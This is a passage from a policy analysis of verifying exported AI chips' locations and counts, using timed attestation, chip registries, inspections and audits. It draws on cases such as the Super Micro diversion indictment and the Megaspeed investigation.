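*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested the idea on a server with Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, using RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measurement devices with published locations. Measurements from the 169 devices that responded placed the server within 44 km of its claimed site and rejected all 11 decoy sites. Another of the paper's tests rejected only nine. Because the devices timed the server's internet connection, the result is better evidence of how well timing can locate a cooperative machine than of how well it can locate a GPU whose holder wants to hide it.

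### Singapore and Johor

The closer the nearest forbidden place is, the faster a reply has to be. The table gives the slowest round trip that would exclude a place, assuming signing takes no time. The distances for Seoul and Gdańsk come from IAPS.

| Landmark in | Place to exclude | Distance | Limit at fiber speed | Limit at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hainan, China | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
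| Seoul | Qingdao, China | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |
| Abu Dhabi | Iran's coast | 240 km | 2.4 ms | 1.6 ms |
| Gdańsk, Poland | Kaliningrad, Russia | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |
| Singapore | Johor Bahru, Malaysia | 20 km | 0.2 ms | 0.13 ms |

A chip in Singapore should be able to respond to a landmark in the same city well within the limit for Hainan, even if signing takes several milliseconds. But a delay of a few tenths of a millisecond in the GPU, the server or a congested router would hide the difference between Singapore and Johor Bahru, which is just across a narrow strait. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for a bill to require location checks on exported chips, claims an accuracy of about 50 miles (80 km) in *The Chip Security Act*. A circle of that radius around a data center in Singapore covers the whole city, much of southern Johor and several Indonesian islands.

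More landmarks help only up to a point. A landmark inside the data center could in principle bring the limit down to a few kilometers, which is still too coarse to distinguish two warehouses on the same street. An uncertainty of just 0.1 ms in the signing time would add 10 km to that limit.

A fairly crude measurement may be enough for the main concern of US export controls, which is whether chips have gone to China. In Singapore, for example, it can give a verifier a useful answer. But an export authorization may allow one data center and not another nearby, perhaps because a different company runs it, and a crude measurement can't tell the two apart. The operator's rack map names the building, and an inspector can confirm that the chips are there. Timed replies can then show that the chips haven't gone to a distant country since the inspection, which neither the map nor the inspection can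 show.

### The H100 prototype and Nvidia's version

Avellar and Grunewald report that someone has built a rudimentary prototype for Nvidia's H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that the demonstration's landmarks were servers on Google Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs on Google's machines. Neither source names the builder or gives a measured accuracy. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, also mentions an H100 demonstration and says the method can achieve country-level precision, but doesn't give test results. The prototype is good evidence that a chip already on the market can take part in the exchange without new hardware, but weak evidence of how the method would perform against a smuggler.

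*Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, by the verification technology company Lucid Computing, describes a more demanding test that is in preparation. Two servers with eight H100s each will supply evidence for several claims, including where the computing takes place, and an independent team will try to defeat the checks. Lucid won't see the test plan in advance, and the results are to be published whether or not they are favorable.

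Nvidia privately demonstrated its own delay-based check before confirming in December 2025 that the check existed. According to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025), it uses the GPU's confidential-computing features, presumably the hardware that signs attestations. TechInformed reports that Nvidia planned to offer it first on Blackwell chips and was exploring options for the older Hopper and Ampere generations.

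Nvidia doesn't appear to have published how many landmarks it uses, where they are, or how accurate the location estimate is in kilometers. It is also unclear whose clock measures the delay. If Nvidia's servers time a reply that the GPU has signed, the operator can slow the reply down but can't speed it up beyond what its connection allows. If the agent on the operator's machine times the exchange and reports the delay, a dishonest operator could presumably change the reported value. BIS would need to know whose clock is used before relying on the result.

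### Cost

In the first estimate, from 2024, IAPS put the cost of setting up a software-only system and running it for several years at less than $1 million. IAPS assumed several dozen landmarks at most, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, and called these server costs "extremely tentative".

Current estimates are higher: under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. The landmark figure assumes 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, according to Transformer, which also attributes the figure to IAPS. Avellar and Grunewald repeated the same totals in September 2026, even though Nvidia had developed its own version by then.

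The range comes entirely from the number of landmarks. Covering a few countries with a high risk of smuggling should cost less than covering the world, and a verifier can rent servers from cloud companies, as in the H100 demonstration. Even the highest cost estimate for landmarks would come to $125 per GPU a year if spread over the 100,000 GPUs that Nvidia says its fleet service already covers. That doesn't include the cost of staff to investigate suspicious readings, and BIS is short of such staff.

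Estimates of how long it would take also differ. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of as little as six months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates two to four years, and rates the method's feasibility as high but its precision as relatively low.

### Where timing fails and custody can help

Anyone who controls the network can slow a reply down. When the verifier calculates only a maximum distance, a delay enlarges the circle in which the chip could be, so it can't make a chip in China appear to be in Singapore. But the verifier has to treat a slow reply as a failure to confirm the location, or a smuggler could evade the check just by adding delay. Systems that try to estimate a chip's most likely position are easier to mislead. IAPS cites a 2010 study by Gill and colleagues in which added delays moved the apparent position by up to 1,000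 km, with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. Custody by an honest operator addresses this problem well, because the operator has no reason to add delay and can repair a slow connection or show the chip to an inspector.

Fast connections are more troublesome because they can make a chip seem nearer to a server than it really is. A verifier that has calibrated its circles to ordinary internet traffic can underestimate the distance if the holder uses a direct private fiber line, which avoids the usual detours. IAPS thinks a capable smuggler could lease such a line without much difficulty. Radio and satellite links can beat even the uncalibrated fiber limit, since their signals travel at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum. GeoComply writes that the laws of physics rule out making a chip seem nearer, and Dorsey likewise says that attackers can only add delay. They are right if the verifier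 uses the vacuum speed and times the real chip. A sensible compromise is to use the fiber limit for routine checks and the vacuum limit where the stakes are high and a landmark is close by. Honest custody also helps, because even if a fast connection disguised a stolen chip's location, an honest operator would see the empty slot and report the chip missing.

Landmarks can be wrong too. In the B200 test, one RIPE Atlas device reported a round trip of under a millisecond, which was impossible given how far away it was registered. The registered location was evidently wrong, and the analysis discarded the device's result because it disagreed with the others. This check is less reliable when an attacker controls many landmarks. IAPS cites work by Jiang and colleagues in which manipulating a third of the landmarks moved the estimated position by about 700 km. GeoComply proposes that landmarks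 time one another, which can catch some of this manipulation.

Guards at the data center do little to protect landmarks elsewhere, so custody doesn't directly close this gap, though an honest inventory would still contradict a false location reading. It also matters who rents out the landmarks, because trusted operators are often cloud companies. Renting landmarks from Microsoft to check Microsoft's chips would give Microsoft control over the equipment used to check them.

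A copied device key also defeats the measurement. A computer near the landmark could use the key to answer quickly and correctly while the real chip ran in another country, so the timing would locate the computer instead of the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognizing GPUs by their physical quirks instead of a stored key. Their early version re-identified up to 100 percent of GPUs in small-scale tests, but those tests don't show how well it would tell apart tens of thousands of chips of the same model. Until such methods mature, the main protection is an honest operator's guards.

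The largest gap is that a chip in a crate or on a shelf can't reply. Transformer reports that, according to investigations, smuggling typically happens in transit. It can also happen after installation. GeoComply cites a report by The Information that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, used Nvidia chips that had passed inspection in data centers in other countries before someone dismantled the servers and shipped them to China. Landmarks would have detected that those chips had stopped replying, but not where they went.

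An honest operator can close much of this gap. Its staff can count the crates on arrival and report any shortage the same day. When a chip later stops replying, they can check whether it is on the repair bench. They can't see what happens between the exporter's warehouse and their loading dock, so for that part of the journey the verifier still depends on the carrier's documents and the exporter's care.

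Some data centers deliberately have no internet connection, so outside landmarks can't reach their chips. For these sites, the CAIS Action Fund suggests on-site audits or certification by an American company that keeps the chips under secure control. The second option is a form of operator custody, and the chips provide no evidence to check it.

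## Counting chips without relying on the operator's inventory

Signatures and timed replies can show that a particular chip exists and is within a certain distance. But an export authorization may cover tens of thousands of chips, and a smuggler needs only some of them. To notice a loss, a verifier has to know how many chips there should be and how many there are, without taking both numbers from the operator.

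### Three counts that should agree

The shipped count comes from the maker's sales records, the exporter's filings with the US government and customs entries at the destination. The reported count comes from the operator's inventory and from what inspectors have seen. The attested count is the number of registered chips that return valid signed replies within a set period, such as a week.

A chip is "registered" if it appears in a chip registry, a list of each exported chip's identity and authorized site that someone other than the operator keeps. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS keep a central registry of serial numbers and owners, so that it can compare everyone's reports with a single record. For an attested count, the registry would also need the identity in each chip's certificate, because otherwise nothing links the printed serial number to the device key.

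Suppose the chipmaker and customs agree that 20,000 chips went to a site. The operator lists 19,950, and 19,700 of those respond to attestation requests during the week. The 50 chips missing from the operator's list call for different questions than the 250 that are listed but did not respond.

| Mismatch | Possible honest explanation | Possible violation |
|---|---|---|
| More shipped than reported | Crates still in transit, or chips already returned or scrapped | Diversion before delivery, or chips kept off the operator's books |
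| More reported than answering | Repairs, spares, network faults | Chips removed or replaced with replicas, or replies blocked |
| More answering than reported | An inventory that is out of date | Computing capacity that the operator is hiding |
| Replies from chips registered to another site | A transfer that nobody recorded | Chips diverted from the other site |

Because export filings are cumulative, the shipped count needs regular corrections for returned, destroyed and transferred chips. Someone other than the operator should confirm each correction, such as the maker for a warranty return or the new holder for a transfer. If BIS copied changes from the operator's spreadsheet into the registry, the counts would agree even if the spreadsheet were false.

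### The Super Micro case

The dummy-server indictment, unsealed in March 2026, describes how the shipped and reported counts can match while the chips are somewhere else. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* names Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of a US server maker; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Super Micro, which isn't a defendant, has acknowledged that it is the server maker.

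Prosecutors allege that the three men arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and to pose as the end user. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The servers contained Nvidia's B200, H100 and H200 chips.

Super Micro's compliance staff audited the buyer in August 2025. To deceive them, the defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replica servers where the real ones were supposed to be. Some of the replicas were allegedly reused at a rented warehouse for a later Commerce Department inspection, with labels and serial-number stickers transferred to them. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the replicas. The U.S. Department of Justice calls this an attempt to pass the inspection but doesn't give the result.

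Besides the replicas, the indictment describes a "friendly" auditor, managed access during audits, and false leases suggesting that the buyer had enough data center space for its purchases, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The same summary dates the Commerce Department's inspection to December 2025. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

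No trial has yet tested these allegations. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts. They include conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). His sentencing is due on September 8, 2027 (Tom's Hardware, *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court moved his trial to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that a grand jury had subpoenaed the company (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). Chang has not appeared in court (Hindustan Times, *The Other Nvidia Romance With an Executive at a Company*).

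Super Micro says it was a victim of the scheme. A review led by its independent directors found no evidence that any current senior manager knew about the alleged diversion. Singapore is investigating possible false declarations over server purchases, and Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer* reports that the country's home affairs ministry and the company disagree about how far Super Micro has cooperated.

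If the allegations are true, the sales records correctly showed how many servers the buyer received, and the warehouses appeared to contain them. An attested count would have differed from both, because none of the servers supposedly in Southeast Asia could have responded to an attestation request from there.

A low attested count wouldn't have been proof by itself, because genuine servers still in their boxes can't attest either. But it would have become harder to explain over time, because AI chips lose value quickly and an honest buyer with $2.5 billion worth of servers has a strong reason to install them promptly. The false leases could suggest that the buyer had somewhere to run the servers, but they couldn't have raised the attested count.

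The buyer in this case owned the servers and wasn't a trusted operator. Replacing thousands of servers inside a Microsoft data center would be much harder because many more people would have to cooperate or fail to notice, although the labels would be just as easy to copy.

### Why a replica can't answer

A replica can carry a copied label, but it can't sign a reply because it has no device key. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening chips by serial number first, then confirming with attestation by a powered-on chip. They expect attestation to take more time and money.

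An inspector could choose a server, have the staff switch it on, and send each GPU a new random number from her own computer. An empty case would return nothing. A server fitted with cheaper GPUs would return the wrong identities, and so would genuine GPUs borrowed from another site, because the registry links each label to a particular key.

A replica could still pass by forwarding the inspector's challenge to the real chip in another country. To prevent this, she can disconnect the server from every network, leaving only the cable to her computer.

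Attestation is harder in a warehouse, where there may be little power and no cooling. An inspector could test a few standalone servers there, but Nvidia's liquid-cooled cabinets need plumbing as well as a lot of electricity. BIS could set a deadline by which chips in stored cabinets must be installed and responding to attestation requests. Until then, the verifier would have to rely on seals, cameras and the word of whoever runs the warehouse.

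### How many chips to check

Checking every chip by hand would take weeks, but a random sample can reveal a large loss quickly. If a share *f* of the chips is missing, one random check has a probability of 1 − *f* of landing on a chip that is present. The probability that *n* checks all do so is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The probability of finding at least one missing chip is therefore

*P = 1 − (1 − f)^n*

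If 1,000 of a site's 20,000 chips are missing, 59 random checks have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95^59) of finding at least one missing chip. Detecting a smaller loss with the same probability takes more checks.

| Chips missing from 20,000 | Share missing | Checks needed for 95 percent | Chance that 300 checks find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 59 | Over 99.9% |
| 200 | 1% | About 300 | 95% |
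| 20 | 0.1% | About 3,000 | 26% |

The size of the site hardly affects the number of checks needed if the share of chips missing stays the same. Finding a 1 percent loss takes about 300 checks whether the site has 20,000 chips or 200,000. But a fixed number of stolen chips is easier to hide at a larger site, because they make up a smaller share of the total.

The formula assumes that the inspector samples at random from a complete list. If she samples from the operator's inventory, a dishonest operator can leave the stolen chips off it, and no sample will include them. Sampling from the registry avoids this.

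It also assumes that she recognizes a missing chip when she comes to one. If a check exposes a missing chip only with probability *q*, the formula becomes

*P = 1 − (1 − qf)^n*

Suppose the operator has replaced 200 of the 20,000 chips with replicas, and the chance *q* that a label check exposes a replica is one in five. Then 300 checks have only a 45 percent chance of finding any. If the replicas look identical to real chips, *q* is zero and label checks will never find one. Attestation brings *q* close to 1, which raises the chance of finding a replica more than doubling or tripling the sample would.

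Where chips can reply over the internet, the verifier can challenge all 20,000 every day instead of sampling them. It can then use site visits to check what the replies can't establish. If 150 chips haven't replied for a month, an inspector should ask to see all 150, plus a random sample of the others in case something is wrong with the remote replies. At sites without an internet connection, a random sample is the main way to check the operator's inventory.

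### Chips that are silent for honest reasons

The verifier needs to know how many chips an honestly run data center is likely to have under repair, on the shelf as spares, or cut off by network faults.

At the replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year measured at the Illinois supercomputing center, a site with 20,000 chips would need about 90 replacements a year. Within about 27 months, more than 200 of the original chips would have left. A verifier who compared only the totals couldn't distinguish those repairs from the theft of 1 percent of the site's chips.

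Repairs can also cause false alarms when inspectors check a random sample. If each replacement leaves the registry out of date for 30 days, about seven chips will be missing for legitimate reasons at any time. A sample of 300 then has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one of them. If inspectors treated any missing chip as a violation, they would wrongly accuse an honest operator in about one of every ten inspections.

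One remedy is for BIS to ask questions when a site's replacements exceed a threshold. If failures are independent of one another, a site that averages 90 replacements a year will usually have between about 70 and 110, so the threshold might be 110. But an employee who stole 15 chips a year would probably not push the total above that.

Documents can close much of this gap because they apply to individual chips. If the maker confirmed the return of each failed chip by its identity, the threshold would apply only to chips that had been silent for, say, two weeks without that confirmation. An honest site should have few such chips, so BIS could set a strict limit without causing constant false alarms.

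A broken chip can't sign anything, so a thief could report a working chip as broken and return a replica or an older part in its place. The maker should be able to recognize its own silicon on a test bench, but only if someone inspects the returned part closely.

The measured rate is uncertain, because it amounts to fewer than five replacements a year among the A100 and H100 chips in the study. Newer chips in denser, hotter cabinets may fail more or less often. BIS would do better to start with a generous threshold and adjust it as each site builds a record of confirmed returns.

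Spare chips are easier to handle because they work, so the operator can register them as spares and rotate them through a test server once a month to answer a challenge.

In an outage, unlike a theft, all the chips in a hall usually stop reporting together and resume together. Any that don't resume need follow-up, because someone could use a power failure to hide their removal.

### Checking sites at the same time

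An operator with several sites could try to have the same chips counted twice. Suppose a company has two data centers an hour's drive apart, each licensed for 20,000 chips, and has secretly sold 1,000 from one of them. If inspectors count racks at the full site on Monday and at the other on Thursday, the company has two days to move 1,000 chips between them, and both sites will appear complete. Similarly, prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that some of the fake hardware used in the August audit was reused in the later government inspection.

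Device keys make this trick much less useful, because a chip from the first site can't sign as a chip from the second. But if the verifier challenges each chip only once a month, the holder could still lend a chip to a barred company nearby and return it before the next check. Challenges at unpredictable hours every day would leave too little time to dismantle a server, move it and reinstall it.

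The length of the counting period matters for the same reason. A chip that responds on Monday and is shipped to China on Tuesday still appears in that week's attested count. A week is a reasonable allowance for outages, but a verifier who suspects diversion could ask every site to respond within the same hour.

The borrowed chips might also belong to another company. An auditor working for one operator couldn't arrange checks at a competitor's data center, but BIS or Nvidia could challenge both companies' chips at the same time. BIS has far too few inspectors to visit every site on the same day, so simultaneous counts are practical mainly when the chips reply remotely.

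### Chips that never entered the registry

A verifier can't detect that a chip is missing if it never knew the chip existed. Suppose the registry lists 20,000 chips at a site, and a reseller in another country has supplied the same operator with 2,000 more that nobody registered. All 20,000 registered chips could respond to attestation requests every day while the other 2,000 went to China, and the attested count would still match the registry.

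A registry of exports could omit chips shipped before it began, chips re-exported by foreign resellers, and chips sold inside the United States and then smuggled out. Avellar and Grunewald would ideally include re-exports, but doubt that every reseller and foreign government would cooperate.

One solution is to start the list of chips at the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a general approach in which a verifier first locates the chips, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then monitors them with cameras or on-chip evidence. It recommends tracking chips through the supply chain rather than searching for secret data centers, partly because so few companies make the chips. Because Nvidia issues the chips' certificates, it should be able to list every data center GPU it has made. BIS could require Nvidia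 to report which customer received each one, including U.S. customers.

For older chips, the verifier would have to rely on declarations and visits. An inspector in the hall can notice racks that aren't on the registry's list and ask for signed replies from the chips in them. The verifier can then find out from Nvidia who originally bought the chips.

### Visits, cameras and returned chips

Someone still has to look at the hardware when the counts disagree. Avellar and Grunewald compare four ways of doing this.

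| Method | Their effectiveness rating | Intrusion | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Inspectors' time and travel |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Mostly during setup | Secure equipment |
| Video walkthrough | Medium | Relatively invasive | Staff time at both ends |
| Random return request | High | Relatively invasive | Shipping, storage and lost computing time |

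On-site inspection is the strongest of these methods for settling a disputed count, because the inspector can open a server, test it and look for chips that aren't on the list. If each check takes five minutes, checking a sample of 300 takes 25 hours of work, or about a day and a half for two people. Avellar and Grunewald also want the company to name its representatives in advance, so that inspectors can check their credentials at the door.

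Auditors can inspect chips by video instead of travelling to the site, using either fixed cameras or a live walkthrough. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses fixed cameras in nuclear inspections and keeps them in containers that reveal tampering. In a walkthrough, the operator's staff carry the camera and follow an auditor's instructions. The main worry is that software could replace the live picture with a synthetic one. Avellar and Grunewald suggest making unscripted requests during the call, using cameras that sign their footage, and placing each fixed camera in view of another.

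A replica looks as convincing on video as it does in person. Adding attestation would make a video inspection harder to fake, because the auditor could ask staff to unplug one server and then check that its chips, and no others, stop responding. To pass with a replica, the operator would need an accomplice with the real server who could follow the instructions in real time.

In a random return request, BIS picks serial numbers from the registry, and the holder has 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Meeting this deadline is meant to show that the chips were already in the country. This is weaker evidence for a standalone H100, which could be flown across much of Asia in a day. A timed reply from the chip just before BIS sends the request would help rule that out.

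Embassy staff would need secure storage and training to recognize swapped serial numbers and replicas. They would also need a compatible server if they wanted the chip to sign a challenge. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

The argument that return requests would add only a small fraction to the replacements data centers already make depends on how many chips BIS asks for. At a site with 20,000 chips and 90 replacements a year, 300 requests would more than quadruple the number of chips removed. Ten requests would be easy to accommodate but would have only about a 10 percent chance of revealing that 1 percent of the chips were missing. Each request is more disruptive in newer cabinets because several processors share a tray.

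In a country with 500,000 chips spread over many owners, 300 return requests would add only about 13 percent to roughly 2,250 ordinary replacements, and would have a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss if 1 percent of the chips were missing. BIS could lend replacements from a reserve stock while it examined the returned chips. Return requests are therefore better suited to checking many small owners, whom inspectors would struggle to visit, than a single large data center run by a trusted operator.

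## Detecting an operator or staff who collude in diversion

Operator custody works only if the people guarding the chips are honest. Collusion means that the operator or its staff help with diversion or barred use. It can be as small as two technicians working with a buyer, or as large as a company knowingly renting thousands of chips to a customer it is barred from serving. A company can also collude because the host state forces it to, but that is a separate problem. A useful measure for each kind of collusion is how many more people the colluders would have to recruit before the evidence no longer contradicted their account.

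### Employees who steal chips

Suppose two technicians remove ten H200s from a site with 20,000 chips over several months and sell them. Custody is fairly good at catching this, because the company is the victim and most of its staff would report a theft. But if one of the thieves files the repair tickets and the other manages the spares, the records will match, and they only have to get the chips past the guards.

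A stolen GPU stops signing replies, so daily attestation checks tell the verifier to within about a day when the chip left its server. The company can look up who badged into the hall that day and save the camera footage before it is overwritten. A yearly stocktake would also reveal the missing chip, but probably too late to save the footage. If the maker has to confirm every returned chip, technicians who report stolen chips as returned also need an accomplice in the maker's returns department, who would have to account for chips that never arrived.

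### Local managers who hide a shortfall

Suppose the site's manager has sold 400 chips, 2 percent of the site's total, without headquarters knowing. Everyone who writes the site's custody records reports to him, and he decides who shows inspectors around. Headquarters has its own purchase records and electricity bills, but the missing chips would lower the electricity bill by only about 2 percent, which a mild month could also explain.

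The attested count would quickly expose the manager. An honest site of this size might at worst have a few dozen chips failing to respond at once, and most would soon respond again or appear in the maker's repair records. The 400 chips he diverted would remain unresponsive, even if he put replicas in their slots. Although he can block replies, he can't forge them, so to hide the diversion he would have to recruit whoever receives them.

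Headquarters could be that recipient, provided nobody at the site can edit the results. Whoever runs the check has to be outside the colluding group, which in this case is only part of the company.

### A company that misreports

If headquarters is lying, its own checks can't be relied on. Suppose it has sold 2,000 chips but reports a full inventory to BIS. It can rewrite the asset database, the repair tickets and its record of attestation results, but not the maker's sales list, the customs entries or the utility's meter readings, which other organizations hold.

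Chip evidence is strong against collusion only if someone outside the company keeps the registry, sends the challenges and checks the signatures. To hide a diversion, the company would then have to extract 2,000 device keys, or forward the challenges to wherever the chips now are without the outside checker noticing the added delay. The checker would notice it if the chips were in Shenzhen, but might not if they were in a warehouse just across the nearest border.

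An easier lie is that the chips no longer exist. The company could report that 2,000 chips had failed or burned, and persuade a recycling contractor to issue certificates of destruction. That takes only one corrupt contractor, possibly a small firm with little to lose. BIS should therefore have an inspector or the chipmaker examine the remains after any large write-off.

### An operator that serves a barred customer

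Suppose instead that all 20,000 chips are in their assigned slots and sign their replies promptly. A company that the United States has barred is using 3,000 of them through a shell company in Singapore, and the operator knows it.

Evidence from the chips is of almost no use in detecting an operator who secretly gives a prohibited customer access to them, because there is nothing wrong with the chips. The custody records include traces of the customer, such as an account file, bills and allocation logs, but the operator writes them all. It doesn't have to corrupt anyone outside the company, since the customer wants secrecy as much as the operator does. Inside the company, the scheme might need only a salesperson and a compliance officer. The engineers who set up the cluster may never learn who is using it.

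Watching for connections from China wouldn't reliably help either. Fortune (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centers and take the models home. Because the engineers carried the data in by hand, its transfer wouldn't have appeared in a log of internet traffic.

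*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes remote access as a path of least resistance for restricted buyers. It cites reports that China-linked actors had reached cloud providers through intermediaries that hid the actors' identities. In such cases the operator may have been deceived rather than complicit, but an outside government would find it hard to tell.

### The Megaspeed affair

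Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips from data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia, is suspected of moving chips to China and of letting Chinese companies use them remotely. According to *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by The Straits Times, Nvidia approved Megaspeed within four days of the company's creation in 2023. Megaspeed later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

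The suspicion about moving chips rests partly on a gap between the number of chips Megaspeed imported and the number Nvidia's staff saw. Trade records show that Megaspeed bought more than $4 billion worth of chips and equipment from Nvidia, according to *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, a CNN report on Scripps News. Bloomberg put the imports at about 136,000 chips, over half of them Blackwell, according to Thairath Online. Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwell GPUs on site visits, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Crypto News Navigator. Epoch AI, a research institute, describes the implied shortfall in Malaysia as tens of thousands of chips.

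A gap like that doesn't prove smuggling, because the chips may be in storage, on order for an unfinished hall or at a site that nobody visited. Nvidia said in December 2025 that an internal review had found no evidence of diversion, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*.

In October 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg about Megaspeed, "We've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one," according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. But even a perfect count of deployed GPUs would reveal the ones Megaspeed never deployed only if someone compared it with the number sold. In December, Huang told two House committees that he didn't recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed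 had not diverted any to China.

The US government began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, when the Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity suggesting possible diversion, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024 over suspected transfer*. The department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS officials and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* that Bloomberg found large imports after that cutoff. A chip maker's refusal to sell doesn't necessarily stop server builders and resellers from supplying the same customer.

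On November 23, 2026, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). That is a lower standard than finding that they had diverted anything.

Then Bloomberg found loan documents that placed a GB300 cabinet and a GB200 server, both with Blackwell chips, in a Shanghai data center with ties to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang (no relation to Jensen Huang). A public warranty database showed that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, had built the cabinet. Gigabyte traced the serial numbers to shipments it had sent to an unnamed Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to *Tchajwanci vystopovali čipy od Nvidie v datovém centru v Šanghaji*, a Czech article in Hospodářské noviny that relays Reuters.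 The firm that pledged the cabinet as collateral says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers, but Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted hardware to the site.

The size of a machine like the GB300 cabinet is much less of an obstacle to smuggling if the buyer is cooperating, or if the cabinet never reaches a guarded hall, though Jensen Huang once said such machines were too big to smuggle.

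The suspicion about remote use is legally different. Cherney, in Reuters, cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's chips in Malaysia and Indonesia appeared to serve customers in China. UA.News relays a Financial Times report that the Chinese company Alibaba lent Megaspeed money through subsidiaries in 2024 and remains its largest customer. But Avellar and Grunewald note that US export rules didn't directly regulate cloud access as of July 2026. BIS announced its controls on remote access only that November, so renting chips to Alibaba before then wouldn't by itself have been a violation.

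Much remains unproven. US authorities have not announced any charges against Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, Malaysia is examining whether Megaspeed's local subsidiary re-exported chips, though the Malaysian prime minister says there is no evidence that any left the country. Singapore is investigating possible false declarations about where the company's servers were going.

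Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census of serial-number labels would be open to doubt, especially since Megaspeed is the law firm's client. A better census would send each chip a fresh challenge, time the replies, and compare the chips' identities with the sales records of Nvidia and the server builders. That could largely establish within weeks which chips are still in Southeast Asia, but not who had been using them.

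### Auditing who used the computing power

A verifier has to track customers to catch remote use. Avellar and Grunewald want cloud providers to check each customer's total computing power against the hours billed and report it twice a year. They rate this check as moderately effective and relatively invasive, but the operator supplies nearly all the figures.

Chip evidence can help a little because it gives the auditor a total that the operator can't understate. If 20,000 chips respond every day for 30 days, the operator had up to 14.4 million chip-hours to sell, and an auditor can ask how they were used. A hidden customer with 3,000 chips would take up 2.16 million of them, or 15 percent. The operator has to record those hours as idle time, its own use or someone else's.

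An auditor can use electricity records to test the claim that the chips were idle. At the ratio of power to chips planned for Microsoft's UAE sites, 3,000 busy H100s would need between 5 and 6 megawatts, and idle ones would need far less. The utility has its own meter, so the operator would have to deceive or recruit the utility too. The auditor could test the claim of internal use by asking what the company had produced with that computing power.

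A sensible colluder would use a front company's name, so the hours, bills and electricity use would all match. The auditor would then have to find out who was behind the company. Bank records show who paid and, unlike invoices, don't come from the operator. Corporate filings can show who lent the money or pledged the collateral, which is how reporters found links between Megaspeed's subsidiaries and Alibaba. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest checking whether a customer's line of business fits its computing use, but they rate this check low because a determined buyer can set up or acquire a plausible-looking AI company.

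Workload evidence shows what kind of computing the chips did. If thousands of chips run in sync for three months, that suggests someone is training a large model, which would be unusual for a hospital or a small consultancy. But a colluding operator could alter ordinary utilization data, and with a stolen processor key it could also fake reports from protected software.

Splitting a workload across clusters makes detection harder. Tang and Tran report that several experts they convened thought a sensitive workload might run across roughly ten clusters. A government would then have to set its reporting threshold about ten times lower, which would bring more researchers and startups under scrutiny. Providers would also have to compare behavior across accounts to spot the connection. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers share information about suspicious customers, as banks do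 to detect fraud. This would help against a customer who deceives several honest providers, but would do little about a provider that splits the account on the customer's behalf. In that case, the most likely source of a tip is an employee.

### When both layers miss the same cases

How much two imperfect checks improve detection depends on whether they miss the same violations. Suppose custody misses 10 percent of violations and chip evidence also misses 10 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and real miss rates could be very different. If the misses are independent, both layers miss 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent of violations.

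That calculation fails if the violations that get past custody also tend to get past chip evidence. When each layer misses a share *p* of violations and the misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the share that both miss is

*P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)*

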